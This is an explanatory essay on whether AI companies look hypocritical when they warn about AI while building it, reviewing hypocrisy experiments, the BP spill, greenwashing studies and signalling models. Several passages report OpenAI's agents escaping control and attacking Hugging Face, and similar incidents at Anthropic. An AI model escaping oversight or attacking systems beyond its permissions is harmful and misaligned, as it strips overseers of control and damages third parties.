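Listeners also differ in how literally they take a promise. Effron and colleagues describe a study in which a manager publicly asked an employee to deliver data by a certain date. The employee hesitated, looked at the others present, and agreed. When he failed to deliver, American participants lowered their opinion of how well his words matched his deeds more than Indian and Taiwanese participants did. One explanation is that the Asian participants paid more attention to his hesitation and the Americans to his words. If a company makes a firm written promise and expresses its doubts only in interviews,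 American readers may therefore hold it to the promise as written.

In their third study, Wagner and colleagues tested "inoculation", in which a firm prepares its audience for information that may conflict with its stated standards. Inoculation reduced perceived hypocrisy and its damage to the firm, whether the statement or the conduct came first. The result fits the experiments on surprise. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jake Teeny, who led those experiments, advises people who fear accusations of hypocrisy to present themselves as open to rational argument, so that a later reversal is less surprising.

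Inoculation looks similar to the flexible stance that hurt the political candidate who said lying was sometimes okay, but it doesn't have to lower the company's standard. A company that says "We intend to run every test before release, but we may fall short" still holds itself to running every test, while one that says "We will run the tests when practical" has given itself permission to skip them. An advance warning, like an honest hypocrite's confession, may protect a company only against the kind of failure it mentions.

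### Changing position before acting

A company can announce that it has changed its mind and then act on its new position, instead of breaking a promise. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) examined how people react when politicians do this, in 15 studies with 5,552 participants, on issues including the death penalty and same-sex marriage. In one scenario, a political leader opposed same-sex marriage and later supported it. Participants thought the change more hypocritical if the leader had first objected out of respect for tradition than if the objection had been the cost of changing government systems.

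Across the studies, participants also judged leaders who abandoned a moral stance to be less effective and less worthy of support. They reacted most strongly when they disagreed with the new position, but even those who fully agreed with it considered the leaders hypocritical. People who think a company was right to change its policy may therefore still hold the change against it.

This result is compatible with the safe-sex study, where an apparent change of heart helped the speaker, because unlike the politician, the student who spoke after the lapse had made no earlier public commitment. Kreps and colleagues found that people regard moral stances as stronger commitments than practical ones and think leaders should keep them. A sincere change of mind can explain why a leader broke such a commitment without excusing the breach.

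The researchers found some evidence that two explanations soften the reaction. Leaders looked more courageous if they cited a transformative experience, or if they blamed outside circumstances instead of admitting a change of opinion. Neither explanation made them look less hypocritical. An AI company that drops a commitment to pause because its competitors would overtake it is blaming outside circumstances, so on this evidence people might admire its realism but still consider it hypocritical.

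Alex Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, quotes the researchers' conclusion that "moral talk is not cheap". Leaders who take a moral stance and later reverse it lose support, so anyone who expects to reverse has a reason not to take one. But this deterrent is imperfect. Kreps told the University of Utah that leaders who take a moral stance "look inspiring and persuasive at first". A leader who wants support now may accept the risk of losing it later, especially if a reversal seems unlikely or far off.

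These findings do not mean that a company should weaken its promises. Kreps and colleagues compared different reasons for holding the same position, whereas the flexible political candidate held a less demanding position. A company could promise to run every safety test and give a practical reason, such as that a dangerous product would drive customers away. If it later broke the promise, people might find it less hypocritical than a company that had called testing a moral duty. But they might also doubt from the start that it would keep testing if unsafe products proved profitable.

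### Promises made by predecessors

In the experiments with Company H and the remorseful chairman, the events were only two weeks apart. Real companies can face much older statements. *Intergenerational Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that people see hypocrisy when one generation of an organisation's members preaches something that another does not practise, even when the two are more than half a century apart. The organisation keeps its identity when its members change, so people still judge a new generation by what earlier ones said or did.

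AI companies are much younger, and some of the people who made their early promises are still in charge. Dario Amodei, for example, led Anthropic in 2023, when it announced its commitment to pause, and later, when it revised the policy. If people hold organisations to the words of members who left decades ago, they will probably also hold an AI company to promises it made a few years ago under its current leader.

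The same reasoning applies when the conduct came first. An organisation's distant past can make people think it has less right to preach, so a company that improves its conduct may still face doubts about its new standards. New leadership could make the reform more believable, but people who see the company as a single actor may keep judging it by what previous leaders did.

### Four sequences for an AI company

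A promise to test a model before release sets a standard of conduct, much like Company H's commitment to the environment, but a warning about AI does not. This table's predictions about promises therefore have closer experimental support than its predictions about warnings, which are extrapolations.

| Sequence | Example | Predicted judgment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn, then release | A company says AI could cause a catastrophe, then launches a stronger model | Hypocritical to people who took the warning as a sign of restraint, much less so to people who took it only as a forecast | Extrapolated from experiments on stated standards |
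| Release, then warn | A company launches a model, then says such models could cause a catastrophe | Less hypocritical than warning first if the company seems to have changed its mind, but suspicious if it carries on as before | Extrapolated from experiments on stated standards and remorse |
| Promise, then break | A company promises safety tests before release, then launches without them | The most hypocritical of the four, even to many supporters | Tested with individuals and consumer companies, but not AI companies |
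| Break, then promise | A company launches without the tests it should have run, then promises to run them next time | Less hypocritical than breaking an existing promise, until the company skips the tests again | Tested with individuals and consumer companies, but not AI companies |

The prediction for "release, then warn" is the least certain because it depends on whether listeners believe the speaker's views have changed. A researcher who resigns from an AI company before warning about its work has stopped taking part in it, which is some evidence of a real change. A company that keeps selling the same product offers no such evidence, and its warning may sound like an excuse or an advertisement for the product's power.

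Many people will also have seen more than one of these sequences. Someone who began using ChatGPT before the extinction statement of May 2023 knows of a release, a warning, and then releases of stronger models. If that person took the warning as remorse, the later releases should look like the chairman's second project. If they took it as a forecast about a technology that many companies are building, the later releases don't contradict what they expected, and the order should matter much less.

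## What happened to companies and campaigners outside the laboratory

The participants who condemned Company H and the remorseful chairman gave up nothing. A driver who wants to punish an oil company has to find another petrol station, and an investor who sells shares in a disgraced firm may take a loss. Field data record choices like these, so they can show whether disapproval changes what people do, but they seldom show why. Researchers usually test people's reasons with survey experiments on invented cases.

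Researchers have found that a company's earlier good statements can either soften or worsen the reaction to a later failure. People who have heard for years that a firm is careful may put the failure down to bad luck, or they may punish the firm more, as the false-signal account predicts, because the failure exposes its statements as false.

### BP's green advertising and the 2010 oil spill

Between 2000 and 2008 the oil company BP advertised itself under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". It adopted a green and yellow sun as its logo and publicised its efforts to reduce environmental harm. Greenpeace and other critics called this greenwashing, meaning it made BP look cleaner than it was, but the campaign worked. In a 2008 survey by the marketing firm Landor Associates, a third of respondents considered BP a green brand, and they ranked it the greenest of the major oil companies. In April 2010,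 a blowout sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and about 206 million gallons of oil leaked from BP's well.

Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, used field data to measure how drivers responded to the BP oil spill. They had prices from 5,526 petrol stations across the eastern and central United States and, for 4,997 stations, the amount of fuel bought with a fleet card, a payment card that businesses and public bodies give to people who drive for work. They compared BP stations with other brands' stations in postal areas that had no BP station, because stations near a BP station might have changed their own prices in response to its troubles. If prices and sales in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any difference that emerged after April 2010 was the effect of the spill.

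In May 2010, the first full month after the spill, BP's prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the comparison stations. Drivers would barely notice that, but the average American station added about 16 cents a gallon to the wholesale price that year, so the fall took up to 18 percent of a station's margin. Over the five months before officials declared the well dead, BP's prices were 1.1 cents lower on average and its fleet-card sales were 4.2 percent lower. Sales fell most in June, by 7.5 percent. Prices then recovered, but sales were still down in the last months of 2010.

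The advertising had reached some cities far more than others, so the researchers could test whether it had reduced the punishment or increased it. A simple comparison of cities could mislead, because BP may have advertised most where people already liked it. Barrage and colleagues therefore used the number of elections in each city. Candidates for mayor, governor and the US Senate buy advertising space, which leaves less for oil companies. Because the law fixes election dates, a city with many elections during BP's advertising campaign saw fewer BP adverts for reasons unrelated to its opinion of the company.

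BP's prices fell less where it had advertised more. By the election method, an extra $3.6 million of advertising reduced the fall by 1.44 cents a gallon, enough to cancel the average drop. The average market had received only $1.64 million of advertising over the whole campaign. Advertising had no detectable benefit for fleet-card sales. People who drive for work may respond differently from other customers, or BP's price cuts may have kept sales similar across cities.

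Advertising may have protected BP beyond the summer. Independent dealers run most American petrol stations under long contracts with a brand, and they can switch if the brand stops being profitable for them. In areas with below-average advertising, BP's share of stations fell about 6 percent from its previous level after the spill, while areas with more advertising showed no detectable decline. Barrage and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because they could not account for everything BP and its competitors did to win customers afterwards.

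To check whether drivers had stayed with BP simply because the brand was familiar, whatever its adverts were about, the researchers separated its corporate and environmental advertising from adverts for individual stations, their shops and BP credit cards. They also rated how green each area was, using its hybrid cars, environmentally certified buildings, Green Party donations and membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. The corporate advertising protected prices more in greener areas, but the local advertising did not. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the election method could not separate two kinds of advertising at once. Still, it suggests that the environmental message helped to protect prices.

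This finding also fits poorly with the false-signal account. People who cared most about the environment had the best reason to feel deceived, yet the advertising seems to have protected BP best among them. Barrage and colleagues suggest that it led drivers to see the spill as bad luck rather than negligence. They had no data on what drivers thought, so some may have considered BP hypocritical and bought its petrol anyway. The timing also helped BP, because the national commission that traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors didn't publish its report until 2011, after the researchers' data end.

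Like an AI company's safety claim, "Beyond Petroleum" described how carefully a company made its product, something customers could not check. If the result carries over, an AI company that advertises its caution will suffer less after an accident whether or not it was cautious. In the case of pollution, Barrage and colleagues doubt that customers will punish false claims enough to keep companies honest, and think taxes or penalties would work better.

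BP's campaign is a much weaker parallel for AI companies' warnings of danger, because it did not tell drivers that BP's wells might blow out. A company that has warned for years that AI agents could escape human control cannot easily call an escape bad luck. When OpenAI's agents escaped, people who had heard the industry's warnings could take the escape as proof that the warnings were honest, but they could also ask why the company had not prepared better for something it expected.

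### When policies run ahead of practice

BP's customers were reacting to a disaster as well as to a contradiction. To separate the two, *The Impact of Perceived Greenwashing on Customer Satisfaction* (Ioannou, Kassinis and Papagiannakis, 2022) looked at companies that delivered less than they had promised on greener products, whether or not they caused a scandal. Their shortfall resembles the one alleged in complaints about AI companies' missing safety reports.

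The researchers' field data cover 202 American companies from 2008 to 2016. They measured satisfaction with the American Customer Satisfaction Index, which surveys about 180,000 customers a year and scores companies out of 100. To measure greenwashing, they took yes-or-no facts about each company from a commercial database and sorted them into stated policies and actual practices. A company's greenwashing score is the share of policies it had adopted minus the share of practices. In 2016 the office supplier Staples had one of two policies and one of three practices, so its score was 0.50 minus 0.33, or 0.17.

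Customers were less satisfied with a company in years when its policies exceeded its practices by more, but the effect was small. If a company went from no gap to the largest possible one, with every policy and no practices, its satisfaction score would fall by about 0.9 points out of 100. By that estimate, Staples' gap lowered its score by about 0.15 points. The effect also seemed to fade quickly, since a gap in one year had a weaker and less certain relationship with satisfaction in the next.

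Ioannou and colleagues then estimated the effects of policies and practices separately. Adopting more policies lowered customer satisfaction when practices stayed the same, but carrying out more practices had no reliable effect. They conclude that customers were punishing companies for overcommitting. If so, a company could avoid the penalty by promising less, without doing anything more for the environment. However, the estimate for practices is imprecise, so carrying out more of them might still raise satisfaction.

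A reputation for good products reduced the damage. The largest possible gap was associated with a loss of about 1.8 points for companies with low brand value, but an estimated 0.2 points for those with high brand value, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used *Fortune* magazine's ratings of companies' innovation and quality instead of brand value.

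This can be reconciled with Dong and colleagues' experiments, in which competent hypocrites provoked more outrage, because a customer can be angry that a company broke its promise and still be happy with its printer. Similarly, the maker of a popular AI model could keep satisfied customers after failing to publish a safety report. Their loyalty would be weak evidence of whether they still believed the company's safety claims.

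The satisfaction survey could not show whether customers knew about the policies or noticed the gap. Ioannou and colleagues therefore added a survey experiment in which 415 Americans read about an invented manufacturer, United Appliances. Participants judged the company hypocritical when it did not implement its policies on green products. This supports hypocrisy as the explanation, but the experiment gave participants the relevant facts. Outside the experiment, few customers are likely to compare a company's environmental policies with its record, which may be one reason the effect in the field data is so small.

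AI safety commitments differ from these policies in who bears the risk. A customer who buys a supposedly green washing machine may feel cheated by the purchase. If an AI company skips a test of whether its model can help with cyberattacks, the likely victims include people who have never used its products. They cannot respond by buying less, and measures of customer satisfaction would not include their reaction.

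### A good reputation in the field where the firm fails

The stock-option scandal of the 2000s is a better test of the penalty, because it involved deliberate acts. A stock option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. Some companies falsely recorded an earlier grant date, when the price had been lower, which gave executives a larger profit. *The impact of the options backdating scandal on shareholders*, by Bernile and Jarrell, describes illegal manipulation at scores of firms.

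Janney and Gove (2011), in *Reputation and corporate social responsibility aberrations, trends, and hypocrisy*, studied how the stock market reacted to firms caught up in the backdating scandal. According to Chen, Hang and colleagues, in *Corporate Social (Ir) responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy*, the market tended to punish a firm more harshly when its good record and its misconduct were in the same field. Backdating is a failure of corporate governance, the rules by which a company controls its managers, so a reputation for good governance protected a firm less than a reputation for, say, helping local charities, and could make the punishment worse.

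Investors can react this way without being morally offended. If a reputation for honest management had raised a firm's share price, the price had further to fall when the reputation proved false. Investors in an AI company could reason similarly after it breaks a safety commitment, particularly if it sells to banks or governments that chose it for its caution. The backdating evidence is less informative about a company that keeps its promises but builds what it warns about, because its investors know it is building AI and usually bought shares for that reason.

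Companies seem to anticipate the penalty for hypocrisy. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) used field data to study firms that earned membership of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies with good records on environmental and social issues, but didn't publicize it. Firms would normally advertise such a prominent certification, but some kept quiet to avoid accusations of hypocrisy. Chen and colleagues report that the threat of these accusations was greater for firms that already had a strong reputation in the field the certification covered.

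These decisions show what managers feared, which is not necessarily how the public would have reacted. If the firms most vulnerable to charges of hypocrisy say nothing, field studies that cover only firms with public claims will include too few of the worst cases and may underestimate the penalty.

An AI company could respond in the same way, by publishing fewer warnings or by keeping quiet about a good result from an outside evaluator. This would protect it from accusations, but the public would know less about the danger. California's disclosure law limits how much a company can withhold, but a company could still write the least demanding safety framework the law permits.

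Chen and colleagues ran four survey experiments to find out when a good record reduces perceived hypocrisy. Participants read about a fictional retailer that helped unemployed young people in rural areas. In one version, it gave 80 percent more than the industry average and donated £2 million every year, regardless of profit. In another, it gave only 30 percent of the average and donated nothing in some unprofitable years. The 100 Americans in the first experiment were more likely to think the generous retailer sincerely cared about other people.

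In the next experiment, 190 British participants also read about a decline in bird numbers that reflected badly on the retailer. A strong record made the firm seem less hypocritical than a weak record or none. In further experiments, participants saw more hypocrisy when the good record and the misconduct concerned the same issue than when they concerned different issues. The samples were smaller than planned because many people failed attention checks, including 110 of the 300 recruits in the British experiment.

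Chen and colleagues argue that a good record makes a firm seem warm, which makes its motives seem genuine. The first experiment gives this explanation little support. The generous retailer did seem warmer and more sincere, but the estimated path from generosity through warmth to sincerity was slightly negative. They attribute the negative sign to a warmth scale on which low numbers meant warm. But reversing that scale would change the sign of both steps in the path, so the sign of the whole path would stay the same. Participants may have judged sincerity more directly, from the retailer's willingness to give when it could not easily afford to.

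### Why earlier words sometimes help and sometimes hurt

Some of the disagreement comes from the comparisons researchers chose. Chen and colleagues compared a firm with a strong record to firms with weak records or none. Wagner and colleagues, who found a penalty, compared speaking before the misconduct with speaking after it. A good record could make a company look better than if it had done nothing, but worse than a company that seems to have learned from its mistakes. The studies also measured different things, as the table shows.

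| Case | Kind of evidence | What the researchers measured | Effect of the earlier claim or record |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP's oil spill | Field data | Petrol prices, fleet-card sales and BP's share of stations | Cushion for prices, possibly for share of stations |
| Green product policies | Field data | Customer satisfaction | Small penalty for promising more than the firm did |
| Option backdating | Field data | Stock market reaction | Harsher punishment if the good record was in the same field |
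| Invented retailer | Survey experiments | Perceived hypocrisy | Cushion, weaker if the misconduct was in the same field |

The distinction between misconduct in the same field as a company's claims and misconduct in another field has the broadest support. It appears among investors, in Chen and colleagues' experiments and in the experiment with Company H. BP is the exception. It advertised its care for the environment and then polluted the sea, yet the advertising protected it.

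Uncertainty about blame could explain the exception. Backdating an option is deliberate, whereas a driver in May 2010 could still believe that BP had been unlucky. Similarly, the executive who promoted only white employees was hurt by his record of championing equality only when his prejudice was clear. Earlier good words may therefore protect a company until the audience is sure it is at fault, and then count against it. No one has tested this by following a single real scandal from the first reports to the official findings, but it fits the cases better than the choice of field alone.

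For an AI company, this would make the official account of an accident especially important. People who trusted the company might excuse a rogue agent as an unforeseeable fault, but that would be much harder if investigators showed that managers knew the controls were weak and ran the test anyway. A missed publication deadline would leave less room for doubt from the start, since anyone can check whether the document exists.

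Habit is a weaker explanation for the protection BP got from its environmental adverts, because they protected it more in greener areas and its local adverts did not, but habit probably matters elsewhere. Barrage and colleagues cite research by Rao and Wang on companies that made false health claims for consumer products. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the companies to stop, demand fell sharply among new customers but much less among existing ones. Existing customers may have bought out of habit, or they may have liked the product for reasons unrelated to the claim. Many AI users likewise chose a chatbot because it writes good code or answers quickly.

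People also have to know about an earlier claim before it can affect them. BP's campaign was famous, and its effect varied with how much advertising a city had received, so awareness clearly mattered. Awareness helps explain the size of a reaction but not its direction, because someone who remembers "Beyond Petroleum" could use it to excuse BP or to condemn it. Most people who use an AI product have probably never read its maker's safety framework, and they are unlikely to feel betrayed when the company changes a paragraph of it. Investors, officials and journalists who did read it may react strongly to the same change.

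None of the studies measured how hard it was for customers to switch to a competitor. Switching from BP was easy, since petrol from another brand works just as well. Difficulty switching could explain the cushion only if switching was harder in the cities where BP had advertised more, and nothing in the data suggests that. Individuals can change chatbots about as easily as petrol stations, but a company that has built its software around one AI model may need months to replace it, and so might stay with a supplier it no longer trusts. Steady sales after an AI firm broke a promise would then be poor evidence that its customers believed its next promise.

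### Climate researchers and solar campaigners

The companies in these studies all claimed to be good. A climate scientist who flies to conferences more closely resembles an AI company that builds what it warns about, because she contributes to the harm she warns about. In survey experiments reported in *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked participants to consider energy-saving advice from a climate researcher and told them about the researcher's carbon footprint, the greenhouse gases released by the researcher's way of life. A large footprint made the researcher less credible and participants less willing to save energy themselves.

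In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), the same team found that a researcher's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies they recommended. Researchers who had since reduced their footprints regained much of their lost credibility. This recovery fits the change-of-heart explanation for order effects, but unlike the chairman's remorse, it was based on something the speaker had done.

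These results are more about a speaker's influence than about whether people believe in the danger. Someone can accept that the planet is warming and still resent a frequent flyer who tells him to stay at home. When an AI company only warns that its technology is dangerous, it asks nothing of most listeners, so they have less to resent. The company is more like the researcher when it asks for something, such as when it calls on governments to slow AI development everywhere.

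The comparison between a climate scientist and an AI company fails most clearly on scale and profit. One scientist's flights make almost no difference to the climate, and she earns nothing from the emissions. A leading AI company is among the main sources of the danger it describes, and it sells the product. Both differences should make the company's conduct look worse. But the company can argue that a competitor would take its place if it stopped, whereas a scientist who takes the train gives no one else a reason to fly. The audience must then judge whether the company's argument is true, which participants in Attari and colleagues' experiments did not have to do.

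Campaigners seem to persuade more people when they follow their own advice. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, studied a programme in 58 Connecticut towns in which local organisers encouraged their neighbours to install home solar panels. Organisers who installed panels through the programme themselves recruited about 63 percent more households than those who did not.

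The organisers chose whether to install panels, and the most enthusiastic or persuasive may have been the most likely to do so. The researchers therefore also ran survey experiments that randomly varied whether an organiser had panels. Participants were again more willing to install when the organiser had done so, apparently because they thought he truly believed in solar power. The result supports the idea that buying panels is a costly signal. Because panels are expensive, buying them makes most sense for someone who expects them to work.

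By the same logic, building AI shows that a company believes in the technology's value, but not that it believes in the danger, and may even suggest that it doesn't. To gain the credibility the solar organisers gained, an AI company would have to accept the restraint it recommends, for instance by delaying a model while it asks other companies to delay theirs. Even then, the evidence would be harder to judge. A neighbour could see the panels on the roof and knew roughly what they cost, but outsiders would have trouble telling how much a delay had cost an AI company, or whether it would have delayed the model anyway for commercial reasons.

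### Who minds climate hypocrisy, and what they do about it

Accusations of hypocrisy are common in climate politics. *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* reports two survey experiments with a total of 962 Americans. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly recorded their plans before collecting the data. In the first, 256 people judged ordinary behaviour such as flying, eating beef and driving to work. Some read that a woman named Sofia had urged her colleagues to cycle for the sake of the environment and then drove every day that month. Others read only that she drove every day. Participants judged the driving more harshly when Sofia had urged her colleagues to cycle.

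In the second experiment, 706 Democrats and Republicans saw invented social media posts about politicians' links to fossil fuels, use of private jets or involvement with the meat industry. They rated this conduct less acceptable when the politician had promoted green principles, at 2.83 on average against 3.49 otherwise. The difference was smaller when the politician was on the participant's own political side. It was also smaller among strong supporters of climate policy.

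Supporters of climate policy were more lenient than opponents, even though a hypocrite embarrasses their cause, perhaps because they cared more about getting the policies passed. Opponents had the most to gain from the charge of hypocrisy. If AI follows the same pattern, people who already doubt that the technology is dangerous will be quicker than those who fear it to hold a company's inconsistency against its warnings. AI may not follow it, because many people who fear AI also distrust the companies, whereas supporters of climate policy may regard a green politician as an ally even when he takes a private jet.

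The researchers also tested whether hypocrisy reduced people's support for the cause itself. Participants divided an imaginary $100 between an environmental charity, a group that denies the danger of climate change, and an unrelated charity, and the researchers promised to make one participant's donation for real. Reading about a hypocrite made people angrier, more frustrated and more worried than reading about a politician who had only caused harm, but it had no detectable effect on how much they gave to the environmental charity.

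Of the findings in these studies, this one comes closest to showing that people judge the message separately from the messenger. Participants thought less of the politician's conduct but did not abandon the cause. Attari and colleagues did find that a speaker's conduct weakened support for policies the speaker recommended, but their participants were responding to that person's own advice, whereas the donors could give to an organisation that had done nothing wrong. People may likewise be more likely to believe an AI company's warning when someone with nothing to sell, such as a university scientist, repeats it. The company's safety claims lack this advantage because they are about the company itself, and an outsider can vouch for them only after seeing what it does.

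## Is the warning sincere, strategic or both?

An AI company's warning about AI is sincere if the company believes it and strategic if the company issues it to gain something, and it can be both. Few people can assess the danger themselves, so they judge the warning partly by guessing why the company gave it.

### Speaking against one's own interest

People tend to find speakers more convincing when the speakers argue against their own interests. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly describes an experiment, published in 1966 by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. A criminal has good reason to want weaker law enforcement, so the obvious explanation for his argument is that he believes it.

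*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied this reasoning more closely. Participants read about a small town whose main employer could either overhaul its waste disposal, at some financial risk, or make gradual changes and risk permanently polluting the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a pro-environment speech. The researchers varied whether he had previously sided with industry or with environmentalists, and whether his audience was likely to agree with him.

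Listeners may doubt a speaker because of knowledge bias, where his background has distorted what he believes. They may also doubt him because of reporting bias, where he shades what he says to please his audience. In one study, participants thought a former ally of environmentalists was sincere when he argued for protecting a river, but he persuaded them less than a former ally of industry who gave the same speech. A lawyer who told his audience what it wanted to hear seemed insincere and was also unpersuasive.

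Sincerity was not enough to persuade people. An AI executive who has worried about superintelligence for years could be sincere and still seem to have a distorted view of the danger.

Wood explains the results with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. If a speaker has an obvious motive for a statement, listeners are less likely to think the facts led him to make it (discounting). If the statement goes against his motives, they are more likely to think so (augmentation). Discounting isn't always strong. In a 1968 study that Wood cites, a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as one about whom listeners had no expectations.

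Wood also expected augmentation to fail when a message was too far from what listeners already believed. Listeners would then doubt that the facts could explain the message, whoever was speaking. Someone who finds the idea of human extinction absurd may look for a hidden motive even in a speaker with nothing to gain.

### Whose interest a warning serves

The chief executive of an AI company who warns about the technology's dangers may lose customers but attract investors. In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* described talk of powerful, dangerous AI as effective for fundraising, because it suggests that only a few companies can build the technology safely, but frightening to consumers. Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before. Yet several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared public anger could grow into a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election.

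An outsider can't easily tell whether a company gains or loses overall by giving a general warning about AI, so such a warning is weak evidence of candour. A company's admission that its own product or controls failed is better evidence, because it helps rivals, regulators and anyone who wants to sue. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei described the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Describing the attack could embarrass a competitor. The admission about Anthropic is more clearly against the company's own interest, although admitting lesser failures may also make a company look honest without doing it much harm.

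### Cheap talk and costly signals

The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's message but wants a different outcome. In the model, the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and messages can be more informative when the two want more similar things.

Suppose the danger of a new AI system lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants precautions that match the danger. The company knows the danger and wants precautions 0.1 higher, perhaps because strict rules would burden its rivals. If the public took the company's exact figures at face value, the company would overstate each one by 0.1. The public would come to expect this and stop believing the figures.

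Two vaguer messages can survive. The company reports "low danger" below a cut-off, x, and "high danger" above it. The public responds to each message with the average danger in that range, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". When the danger is exactly at the cut-off, the company must be equally content with either response, so the level it wants, x + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

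x + 0.1 = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 0.3.

A warning of "high danger" therefore covers everything from 0.3 to 1. The company never lies, but its warning doesn't distinguish moderate danger from extreme danger. If the company wanted precautions 0.25 or more above the public's choice, the cut-off would fall to zero and its warnings would carry no information.

A company making safety claims usually wants people to take fewer precautions than they would choose for themselves. If it wants precautions to be 0.1 lower, the cut-off moves to 0.7, and "low danger" covers everything below that. The public then learns less when the company reassures them than when it admits that its model is dangerous.

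These messages are cheap talk because the sender loses the same amount whether or not they are true. Even a warning that frightens away customers is cheap talk if a false one would frighten away just as many, because the loss then doesn't help anyone tell whether the warning is true.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when the cost of a signal makes it informative. In its example, an employer can't see which applicants produce 1 unit of value and which produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, in money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units therefore raises an applicant's pay by 1. The more productive applicants get the education because it costs them only 0.75, while the less productive go without because it would cost them 1.5. Education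 then identifies the productive applicants even though it has taught them nothing useful. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

When an AI company delays a profitable model, it loses revenue whether or not it believes the model is dangerous. A company that believes in the danger has more reason to accept that loss, because it also values the reduction in risk. A delay is therefore some evidence that the warning is sincere, unless the model was not ready anyway or the company expects the good publicity to be worth more than the lost sales.

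Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signalling theory to AI developers and argues that declarations of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent unless they reliably accompany ethical behaviour. Rosenstock also notes that a company may be unable to send costly signals and remain competitive. The companies willing to give the most convincing evidence of their concern could therefore fall behind.

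### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much a warning and a delay might each change a listener's mind. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a listener thinks a company is either sincere, meaning that it believes its warnings, or purely strategic, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. She thinks a sincere company would issue a warning with probability 0.9 and a strategic one with probability 0.6. After hearing a warning, her probability that the company is sincere is

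(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

The warning does little to change an observer's belief about whether the company is sincere, because a strategic company would probably have given it too. Next she watches whether the company holds back a profitable model, which she thinks a sincere company would do with probability 0.4 and a strategic one with probability 0.1.

| What the company does after warning | Calculation | Probability that it is sincere |
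|---|---|---|
| Delays the model | (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1) | About 0.86 |
| Releases it on schedule | (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) | 0.5 |

If the company releases the model on schedule, her belief in its sincerity returns to what it was before the warning. The release doesn't prove the company insincere, because in this example 60 percent of sincere companies would do the same.

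The calculation assumes that a company is either wholly sincere or wholly strategic, that once the listener knows which type it is, its warning doesn't help her predict whether it will delay, and that her probabilities are roughly right. The last assumption is the hardest to defend. If a strategic company would delay as often as a sincere one, her estimate stays at 0.6 after a delay. The result also concerns only what the company believes, and either type could be right or wrong about the danger.

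People also start with very different beliefs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says nobody can read Amodei's September essay neutrally, because readers who consider him "the good AI guy" will see responsible leadership and those who consider him a huckster will see more salesmanship. In the example, the warning would move an admirer from 0.9 to 0.93 and a sceptic from 0.1 to 0.14. Both would have updated correctly, but they would still disagree almost completely.

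### Marketing, distraction and regulation

Critics have suggested several ways a company could profit from frightening people. Alexander (2026) describes three of them in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and rejects them all.

The marketing explanation is that companies warn of danger to make their AI look powerful, since an AI that could kill everyone must be clever enough to help run a business. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive quoted by Axios, called the warnings partly fundraising and partly companies "justifying their existence". Investors may well respond to the warnings, but a company can also advertise its model's power by showing that it writes good software, without giving voters a reason to restrict it. Alexander considers all these supposed plots "incredibly dumb". Marketing is a better explanation for enthusiastic claims about a model's abilities than for requests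 that the government have the power to block its release.

The second suspicion is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that already exist. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that the focus on existential risk pushed aside other safety problems, and pointed out that AI systems in military technology "are already used to kill people". The same report lists environmental damage, surveillance and uncontrolled hacking among the subjects companies would find less comfortable.

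Hacking doesn't fit this explanation well, because Amodei made the Hugging Face attack one of his two main reasons for slowing down. Shoker's point about warfare is harder to answer. It also doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even a sincere warning can draw attention away from other subjects, so someone can agree with her about the effect and still believe the warning.

Alexander thinks the most popular cynical explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. If people believe AI is too dangerous for most companies to build, the government might let only a few politically connected companies build it. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control, or automate AI research. Axios immediately predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)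 that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

Karpf argues more specifically that Anthropic wants the government to require the kinds of testing and auditing it has already adopted, which would give it an advantage over competitors that haven't. In a post on X, Amodei wrote that it is "overly simplified" to equate regulation with regulatory capture and concentrated power, since many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that he has also repeatedly argued for exempting smaller companies that don't build the most advanced models.

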